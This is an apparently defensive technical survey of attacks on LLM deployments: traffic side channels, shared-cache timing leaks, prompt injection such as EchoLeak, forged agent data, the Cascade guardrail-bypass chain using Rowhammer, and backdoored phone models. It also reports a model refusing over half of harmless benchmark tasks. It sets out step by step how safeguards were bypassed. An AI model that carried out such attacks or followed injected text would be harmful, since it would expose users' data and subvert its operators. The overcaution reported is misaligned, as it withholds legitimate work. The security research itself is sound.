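In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic, the legality of money laundering. They asked 28 commercial models whether it is legal, using 100 wordings 100 times each, and mixed these requests with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets and tested them on 20 wordings left out of training.

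Recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or summarised both in one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. They report scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows only 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

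Packet sizes alone were usually enough for the attack to score highly. Sending several tokens together didn't always protect against it. The attack still scored 99% on two of Alibaba's Qwen models that sent about four tokens at a time.

The test was also narrow, because all 100 wordings ask nearly the same question and the answers are probably much alike. The unrelated questions were a random sample, so few are likely to concern financial crime. The classifier may therefore recognise only answers to that one question, and could do worse at distinguishing money laundering from a related topic such as tax evasion.

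### One conversation in 10,000

Nearly half of the conversations that McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering. An internet provider would see very few. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, then

precision = r/(r + 10,000 × f),

where r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of other conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. Suppose r is 20% and f is only 0.1%. Among roughly a million conversations, about 100 are on the topic and the classifier flags 20 of them, along with about 1,000 others. Only 2% of the flagged conversations are on the topic.

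McDonald and Bar Or projected a precision of 100% for 17 models at a recall of 5% to 20%. Microsoft, their employer, publicly described this as "no false alarms", but added that the figures were projections limited by the volume and variety of the data.

The paper doesn't give the number of unrelated conversations in the test, but its results suggest about 2,343. For four models, precision was 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which by the formula above puts f at about 1 in 2,346. One fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions is 2,343, so this looks like one false alarm among 2,343 conversations. Two other values in the same column, 3.8% and 2.8%, fit three and four false alarms. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,343 unrelated conversations.

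The test included too few unrelated conversations to support the projected precision. If the true false-positive rate were 0.13%, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms, and precision at a recall of 20% would be only about 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that precision was at least 90% would have required about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm. The projections are also fragile. For Claude 3 Haiku, projected precision fell from 100% at a recall of 5% to 2.3% at a recall of 10%, a drop that one false alarm would explain.

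The true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 100%, and even a low value could be useful to a government. At 2% precision, one flagged conversation in 50 is on the topic, compared with one in 10,000 at random. Flags on several conversations from the same person would narrow the search further. With the rates above, a flag is 200 times as likely for a conversation on the topic as for any other, so two independent flags would raise the probability that the person is discussing the topic from 1 in 10,000 to about 80%. But the flags may not be independent, since someone who often asks about tax law could set off the same false alarm every time.

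### Reconstructing whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover both the user's prompt and the reply. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim and knows what kind of requests it handles. The attacker first sends thousands of similar requests and stores each conversation with its traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, the attack works in four steps:

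1. A classifier predicts the topic, and a search finds stored conversations with similar traffic.
2. A local language model writes a reply in their style, using only tokens that fit the observed lengths.
3. A reasoning model guesses which prompt could have produced that reply.
4. The attacker sends the guessed prompts to the real application, keeps those whose traffic is closest to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

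The abstract reports that NetEcho recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. This figure is an average of text-similarity scores: about 80% for medical prompts and legal replies, 65% for medical replies and 55% for legal prompts. It doesn't mean that an eavesdropper can read 70% of the words.

Much of the similarity also comes from the form of the requests. The medical prompts were structured questionnaires, and the ones the search picked from the attacker's own collection already scored about 80% before reconstruction. For legal replies, reconstruction raised the average similarity from 63% to 91% with DeepSeek's chatbot, but only to 64% with GPT-4o's API.

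The topic was easier to recover, and for a patient it may be the most sensitive part of the conversation. With ten possible diagnoses, the classifier picked the right one 98% of the time for DeepSeek's chatbot and 73% of the time for GPT-4o's API.

### What agents give away

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they search, call other software and return files. For example, an agent that generates an image sends some text, pauses, and transfers a large amount of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used such patterns to distinguish five kinds of agent behaviour with 94% accuracy and to identify which of 50 agents someone was using with 87% accuracy.

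They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. Someone who often uses a diagnosis agent, for example, may be a doctor. The correct occupation group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 74% of simulated users and 69% of 49 real people, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The simulated users came from occupations where language models are especially useful. When all occupations were included, the rate for simulated users fell to 59%.

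Encrypted traffic can also reveal what a team of agents is working on. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the encrypted traffic between teams of agents and their model, but not the messages between the agents. A classifier distinguished ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, with about 85% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 67% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Without packet sizes, it was 54% to 59%, so padding every packet to the same length wouldn't fully hide the task. However, a classifier trained on one form of organisation identified only 52% of tasks correctly when the agents used the other.

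At the company with the email assistant, a network observer might be able to tell whether the assistant is searching a mailbox or writing a long draft. Combining this with the time of day and the employee's network address could reveal more than any one of these facts alone.

### What one customer can learn from another

Other users can exploit a shared key-value cache, because the first token of a reply arrives sooner when the prompt begins with text already in the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that servers divide prompts into blocks and identify each block by a hash:

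h₀ = H(first B tokens), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens),

where H is the hash function and B is the number of tokens in a block. Each hash depends on all the text up to that point, but not on who sent it. One customer's request can therefore match a block that another customer's request created.

An employee who suspects that a colleague has asked the assistant to analyse a certain contract can test this by sending a prompt that starts the same way and measuring the delay. An unusually fast response suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. The employee gets only one clean measurement per guess, because the guess then enters the cache.

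The size of the cache's blocks determines how hard it is to find unknown text. Suppose the attacker knows a prompt except for a four-digit code at the end, with one token per digit. If the cache matches token by token, the attacker can find the digits one after another, in at most 40 guesses. If it matches only whole blocks, the attacker must get all four digits right at once, which can take 10,000 guesses. Reusing one more token saves very little time, though, so guessing digit by digit requires extremely precise measurements.

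Some commercial services have shared caches between customers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers using only their own accounts. They sent a random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same beginning from another, and compared the second prompt's response time with those of new random prompts. At seven providers, including OpenAI, the second account got faster replies than chance could explain. At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results. The audit does not show that anyone used this leak to read a stranger's prompt.

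The simplest defence is to include a different secret value for each customer in the first hash. This changes all later hashes too, so customers can match only their own text. vLLM has an option for this. The server then has to process a public document again for each customer who sends it, so the amount of extra computation depends on how much text customers have in common.

*Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and slows down suspicious replies instead. It delays the whole reply, because if it held back only the first token, the server would keep generating during the delay and the next tokens would arrive in a burst that revealed it. An attacker could also send several guesses at once and see which reply comes back first, so Mirage holds such replies and releases them as a group. Ordinary users don't wait for a group, but the protection depends on recognising an attack before the attacker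 has learned much.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Three defences against network observers still let a service stream its responses. Random padding adds text of random length to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and dummy packets add false messages between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or compared them on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. They tested padding on live traffic and simulated the other two.

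| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per token |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removed the practical risk, even though the score fell by less than five points. Base rates partly support this judgment. In their first round of tests, the same model scored 93.4% without padding, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%. Batching also worked much better for most other models, where grouping five tokens together removed most of the risk.

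Random padding hides the length of one token better than the length of a whole reply. If the server adds between 0 and 36 characters to each token, with every length equally likely, the padding has a standard deviation of about 11 characters, far more than token lengths usually vary. Over 400 tokens, deviations from the average padding mostly cancel, leaving the total uncertain by only about 214 characters. The reply has about 1,800 characters, so an observer can still estimate its length to within roughly 12%.

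Padding also leaves the bursts from speculative decoding visible. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured how often their classifier picked the correct diagnosis out of ten without knowing token lengths. For DeepSeek's chatbot, which produces several tokens at a time, accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. For a chatbot based on GPT-4o, whose bursts revealed nothing useful, it fell from 92% to 11%, about the same as guessing. Services that use speculative decoding therefore need to hide timing as well as token lengths.

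Dummy packets have to be numerous to work. In the same study, adding 20% more packets left the classifier's accuracy above 75% in five of six tests. Doubling the number of packets cut accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

Sending packets of fixed size at a constant rate would hide much more, but it wastes bandwidth and slows replies. A service can also send each reply whole, which hides the individual tokens but still reveals the reply's length and the total response time. McDonald and Bar Or cite research that used the total response time to infer the target language of a translation. This works because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

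### Which services still leak

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, and most of the other companies Weiss and colleagues had contacted fixed their services within a month. After the Whisper Leak disclosure, OpenAI and xAI added defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research, but passive eavesdropping leaves no trace for a victim to find.

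The sources disagree about which providers pad API traffic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that in October 2025 the GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots combined padding with batching, but they knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that claimed to use padding. McDonald and Bar Or, however, link OpenAI's fix to a change in its API software, and Microsoft reports that OpenAI and Azure pad streamed responses with random text. The use of padding may have varied between products or changed between the two studies.

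The leak persists in 2026 wherever servers stream without protection. In September, Pouryousef and colleagues identified with about 96% accuracy which of ten models had produced a reply. They also used the reply's traffic alone to recognise, with 67% accuracy, which of six kinds of request a user had made, compared with 17% for guessing. Rewording the prompts lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93% to 70%. They ran all the models on their own server, so the results don't show how well the commercial fixes work now.

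A provider's fix may also fail to reach the final user. Many companies receive a model's reply through an API and pass it on to the browser with standard web software. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that this software typically sends the text token by token, without the provider's padding or batching. The fix then protects only the provider's connection to the company, not the company's connection to its staff or customers.

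The company with the email assistant runs its own inference server, so its engineers would have to add any protection themselves. They could keep streaming answers to short questions and send each email draft only once it is complete. Employees would wait a few seconds longer for a draft, and an observer would see its approximate length but not the length of each token.

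## Prompt injection in applications and agents

Anyone who sends the company an email can put text into the email assistant's input and may be able to control what the assistant does next, whereas a network observer can only watch its traffic. The sender doesn't need access to the company's machines or knowledge of the model's weights. Because the attack arrives in the material the model has to read, a model that runs exactly as tested can still be vulnerable.

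Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instruction, and indirect when the attacker hides it in something the model reads on another person's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

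### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work here

Suppose a web shop looks up a customer's orders by pasting the name from a web form into a database command:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Dana'

If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the first quotation mark ends the name early. The database treats the rest as part of the command and returns everybody's orders, because the condition '1'='1' is always true. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name. The database parses the command before it fills the slot, so it treats whatever the visitor types as plain text.

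A language model has no such slot, because instructions and emails reach it in the same sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This makes attacks less likely to work, but nothing in the software stops the marked text from influencing the output. If something did, the assistant couldn't summarise the email.

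David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges can trick into misusing its own privileges. SQL injection became rare only after years of breaches, and David C warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave.

### An email that made Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three safeguards.

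The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch instructions aimed at Copilot, but it missed this email because the attacker wrote it as if to a human reader. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions make Copilot put the most sensitive information it has found into a web address and include that address in its answer.

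Copilot couldn't send emails, so the data had to leave in a web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but overlooked a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used the address of an image, which the employee's software fetches automatically. Another safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

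Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and knew of no real attacks. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection took data from a production system. At most, it was the first known case that needed no click from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link that the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed this vulnerability in July 2024. A later attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's URL from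 OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have had no record of the traffic.

All three were demonstrations by researchers, but by 2026 attackers were trying the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. The pages show that someone attempted the attack, but not that any agent paid. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

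### Making the model resist

Developers can try to stop the model from following injected instructions, or they can accept that it sometimes will and limit the damage. Defences of the first kind include prompts that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, training on examples of injections, and filters that scan incoming text. Some rely on a test the attacker doesn't know about. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool calls, the calls probably came from the text the agent had read.

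Many of these defences did well in published tests, but the tests often used fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models with methods adapted to each, as some of the same researchers had done earlier for image classifiers. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's restrictions. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and held a contest with more than 500 people.

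Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For two prompt-based defences, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Against the most resistant of four filters, the success rate was still 71%.

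On a selection of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, a simple gradient-based program does better than any person.

These rates are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the attacks on filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider emailing a company wouldn't see. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a company shouldn't rely on one to protect an agent that could do serious harm.

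Filters can also stop an agent from doing its job. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), from November, tested several defences on newly written attacks, because a selection of older benchmark attacks never worked on its recent base model. Without a defence, 17.5% of the new attacks succeeded. Two filters each reduced this to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with one filter and only 40% with the other. MELON and a specially trained model gave no protection, with attack success rates of 20% and 17.5%. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 cases, so small differences between them mean little.

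### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, assumes that injected text will sometimes deceive a model. It divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

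Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find Monday's meeting notes and send Dana a summary. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends Dana the result. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a bad summary, because the program has no forwarding step and the notes cannot add one.

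Injected text can still corrupt the data in a planned step. If the program takes Dana's address from the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute a different one. Because the system records where each value came from, the company can set a policy that private text never goes to an address found in an outside document, but someone has to write such policies for every tool.

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original result as 67% of tasks completed. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, retested CaMeL in October with newer models. They divided the tools among several agents under a coordinator and measured task completion with no attack under way. The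 last column shows their extension, multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
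| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark looks like a security test. Its task figures cover only the other 45.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by about half. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public contest in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model included.

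Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write the whole program before any data arrives. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a client's email requests, the planning model can't know which steps to include. AgentDojo's count of tasks completed during an attack is also flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the injected text sometimes replaces information the task needs, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task under any defence.

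The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In one, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. CaMeL kept the websites' text away from the coordinator's planning model, but the coordinator's program pasted that text into a request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and sent the attacker's link to a third person. Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately and rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

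CaMeL has other limitations. Tallam and Miller point out that it trusts the user's request, so an employee who pastes in a stranger's text can defeat it. They also describe side channels. For example, if a program fetches a page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the visits. The quarantined model also adds delay and expense. CaMeL wouldn't help much if the planning model were malicious, like the agents whose backdoors appear after rounding. In the November test with new attacks, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

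### False data instead of instructions

Some attacks contain no instruction for a filter to find. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, forged the information an agent uses to judge its sources. For example, an email tool returns a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, but the attacker writes the body and can make part of it look like the start of another email from a colleague. Ordinary software treats that part as body text, but a language model may take it for a second, genuine email and carry out the user's request with false data.

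Six models from the second half of 2025 accepted forged data in 31% to 43% of tests with structured records and in 33% to 100% of tests with web pages. Choi and colleagues tested several agent defences with GPT-5.2. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

The attack also worked on real products, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A stranger's comment on a software project could appear to come from the project's maintainer and lead the agent to run the stranger's command. All three agents ask the user to approve the command before running it, but they justified it by citing the supposed maintainer, so a user would probably agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

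Separating the planning model from the data doesn't prevent this, because the quarantined model can still return a forged value. Tracking where values came from can prevent it if the policies are precise enough. A defence with less overhead adds a new random string that the attacker can't predict to each field name. This reduced the attack's success rate to 3% or less unless the attacker guessed the string, but it works only for data with named fields or identifiers.

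### The Rule of Two

A company that can't afford CaMeL's lost tasks can restrict the agent more crudely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

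The email assistant has all three properties. Its developers could let it read only emails from trusted senders, which removes the first property. They could cut it off from the mailbox, but that would make it nearly useless. Or they could let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after an employee has checked the draft. Having an employee check each draft probably suits this company best, since the assistant's main job is to draft replies.

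EchoLeak shows how easily developers could overlook one of the properties. Copilot couldn't send emails, but it could communicate with an outside server by displaying an image. Human approval is also a weak control if the agent's explanation rests on forged data, and Meta itself warns that users may confirm without reading. The rule doesn't address milder harm, such as a false statement in a summary.

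### Low rates and many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance, 100 attempts 63%, and 500 attempts over 99%.

Real attempts are not independent. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, gives success rates for attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula would give 86% after only ten attempts. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so an attempt was more likely to fail if earlier ones had failed. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted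 coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a rate measured in one application is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, and its system card, as cited by Digital Applied (2026), gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 56%. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero, which may mean that the attacks improved between the two tests.

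Defenders can also try to reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1% and the company blocks a sender after ten attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds stays below 10%. Limiting attempts works less well if the company uses an open-weight model, because an attacker can practise on a private copy first and send only the email that worked there.

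## Attacks that combine layers, and defences that span them

EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with gaps in Microsoft's link filter and its list of approved image sites, and it needed all of them to get private data out of the company. Many published attacks require the attacker to have some form of access already, such as a copy of the model's weights, a program running on the same machine or write access to a database. A flaw in another part of the system can sometimes provide that access.

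### How one flaw supplies what another attack needs

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) review attacks on compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases and ordinary software. They argue that an attacker who combines attacks can start with less access than each attack requires alone.

Suppose an attacker wants the email assistant to repeat a false bank account number. The attacker could plant a false document in the collection that the assistant searches, but companies usually control who may add documents. A SQL injection flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such assistants, could have let someone with no rights to the database insert the document.

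Hardware attacks can also help attacks on the model. For example, a side channel reveals the network's structure, which the attacker uses to train a better copy. A copy of the model can in turn help a hardware attack, because the attacker can search it for the few bits worth flipping.

Combining attacks makes sense only if the combined attack's requirements are easier to meet than the original's. Some of the review's proposals fail this test. In one, the attacker steals a model by getting a tampered accelerator into the data centre and taking over the software that decides which machine runs the model. Anyone who could do that could probably copy the weights directly. Every extra step can also fail. If three independent steps each work 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time.

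### Cascade, step by step

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a tool that searches about 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 known software flaws and a set of hardware attacks for useful combinations. The main example is a jailbreak of a system with three models. A query enhancer rewrites each request, a guardrail decides whether the request is safe, and a generator writes the answer. The attacker has a suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes the generator answer a harmful request. The suffix works only if its exact tokens reach the generator, so the enhancer's rewriting spoils it, and the guardrail may block the request anyway.

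The first step uses a software flaw to crash the query enhancer. Developers often treat this component as optional, so when it fails, the system passes requests on unchanged.

The second step uses Rowhammer to change the guardrail's copy of the request in memory, leaving the generator's separate copy intact. Banerjee and colleagues tried three kinds of bit flip. The first flipped the lowest bit of a token's number to replace a dangerous word with an unrelated one ("bomb" became "YT"), and the guardrail then passed 82% of 50 harmful prompts. The other two targeted the attention mask, a list that marks each token with 1 if the model should use it and 0 if not. Setting a dangerous word's mark to 0 worked 72% of the time. Raising a random token's mark from 1 to at least 262,145, which takes one flip, worked 94% of the time because that token then outweighed all the others.

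In the third step, the suffix gets past the generator's own safety training. A gradient search found working suffixes for 41 prompts, a success rate of about 80%. Each search took an average of two hours on four GPUs.

Multiplying the rates gives the combined success rate for the best kind of flip:

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75.

The first number is the probability of producing the required bit flip. Banerjee and colleagues took it from another group's work on Rowhammer in DDR5, the main memory of ordinary computers, and report no Rowhammer experiments of their own. It is probably too high for this attack, because a guardrail holds a request in memory only while checking it, whereas a model's weights stay there for as long as the model runs. The attacker therefore has much less time to flip the right bit.

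The formula also leaves out the first step, as if the crash always worked. The flaws they cite in LangChain and a similar toolkit date from 2023 and 2024, so an attacker would need an outdated installation or a new flaw. They also assume that the attacker knows how the system fits together and can run programs on the machine that hosts the guardrail. They tested parts of the second and third steps and calculated the result for the whole chain. In their abstract they mention a second attack, which redirects an agent into sending private data to a malicious application, but the paper has no case study of it.

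Few attackers would go to this trouble for a harmful answer when they could remove the safety training from an open-weight model on their own computer. Two design faults matter more than the jailbreak because other attacks could exploit them too: the system skips a safety component that has crashed, and the guardrail checks one copy of the request while the generator answers another. Engineers could make the system refuse requests whenever a component is down, but then an attacker who crashes the enhancer also stops the service. They could also compare hashes of the two copies before releasing an answer. This would take almost no computation and would expose the changed word, but it would expose a changed attention mask only if the hash covered the mask too.

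### When the attacker owns the device

Cascade's attacker has to gain access to the victim's machine, but the developer of a phone app sends the model to a device that an attacker may own.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added backdoors to compiled models from phone apps without access to the models' training data. They converted the model file back into a graph of operations and added a small second network that detects a trigger, such as a particular sign in front of the camera. When this detector finds the trigger, a few arithmetic operations replace the model's answer with the attacker's. ImpNet later did much the same from inside a compiler. They then rebuilt the file and put it back in the app. The attacker trains the detector on images generated from a public dataset, which requires no information about the victim's model, and so can reuse it in other apps.

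The backdoor delayed each answer by less than 2 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a trigger success rate of 93.5%, but the detector found 89.3% of regularly shaped triggers in pictures taken by 30 users, and this second figure is the better guide to how often the attack would work. Of 116 Android apps that used neural networks, 54, including apps for face authentication and traffic-sign recognition, had models that were easy to replace.

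Changing the model on one's own phone harms nobody else unless the model is used to check the phone's owner. For example, a fraudster could alter a bank app's face check if it runs on the phone. Otherwise, the attacker has to get the altered app onto other people's phones to harm them. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *SoK*, a review of AI on phones. They consider attacks on the model file more practical than attacks that depend on controlling what another user's camera or microphone records.

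An attacker can also extract the model to prepare inputs that fool it. One study in the review identified the public model that each app's model was based on, and used that public model to fool 38 of 53 apps. The table gives the review's figures for four defences.

| Defence | Measured benefit | Measured cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMO scrambles the stored weights | Attackers extracted 52.5% of weights instead of 98.8% | 28% more memory | Watch the app combine the pieces as it runs |
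| MMGuard ties the model to one app and checks its hash | Stolen or altered models stop working | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer; automatic protection worked for 37 of 43 apps | Edit the check out of the app |
| TZ-LLM runs a language model in a protected part of the processor | Hides weights and conversations from the phone's operating system | First token takes 5% to 28% longer | Attack the model through its inputs |
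| THEMIS hides a watermark in the weights | Owners can recognise copies in over 80% of cases | Accuracy falls by up to 12.8% if labelled data is missing | Use the stolen model anyway |

Most of these defences protect the developer's property more than the user. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in 71 papers. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned model theft, but half of the defences did. Adversarial attacks made up roughly a third of the attack papers, and no defence paper addressed them. Developers can still defend against adversarial examples on phones by training a model on them before putting it in an app.

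### Checks that a later step can invalidate

In Cascade, the guardrail approves a text that differs from the one the generator receives. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and versions of it occur throughout the path from download to application.

| Check | Later step | Why the result may no longer hold | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor scan of the weights | Compilation | Small rounding differences can switch on a dormant backdoor | The compiled model on the production GPU |
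| Tests at full precision | Quantization | The weights take new values, which the publisher may have planned | The quantized model |
| Publisher's signature | Quantization | The signature doesn't cover the new file | The company's own signature on the build it tested |
| Hash of the weights file | Loading into shared memory | A bit flip changes the copy in memory but not the file | The copy in memory, repeatedly |
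| Differential privacy in training | Adding a component that uses the same private data | The component can leak what the training protected | The privacy loss of the whole system |
| Encryption of the connection | Streaming token by token | Packet sizes and timing reveal the topic | The traffic as an observer would record it |
| Filter on the user's request | Tool call | The tool returns text that the filter never examined | Every tool result, and every command before it runs |
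| Integrity check in a phone app | Installation on the attacker's phone | The owner can edit the check | The result on the developer's server |

Differential privacy is the only guarantee in the table that engineers can work out for a whole system by adding up the values for its parts. If training has a privacy loss ε of 2 and a filter built from the same records has an ε of 3, the whole system has an ε of at most 5. If the filter is not differentially private, the whole system has no differential privacy guarantee.

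### Following the model through

Testing the deployed form addresses the first two rows of the table, although it can't find a secret trigger. It also multiplies the work. A company that uses two types of GPU, three quantization formats and two compiler versions has 12 combinations to test, and has to retest after each update.

Comparing the original and deployed versions on real requests can find a trigger that nobody guessed, if the sample contains it. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 requests. An attacker who uses the trigger once a year would almost certainly avoid detection. The comparison also misses ordinary backdoors, which behave the same way in both versions. With language models, engineers should compare the logits on identical text, since harmless rounding differences can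 change a whole reply. The company pays for a second copy of the model and for the time its engineers spend on false alarms.

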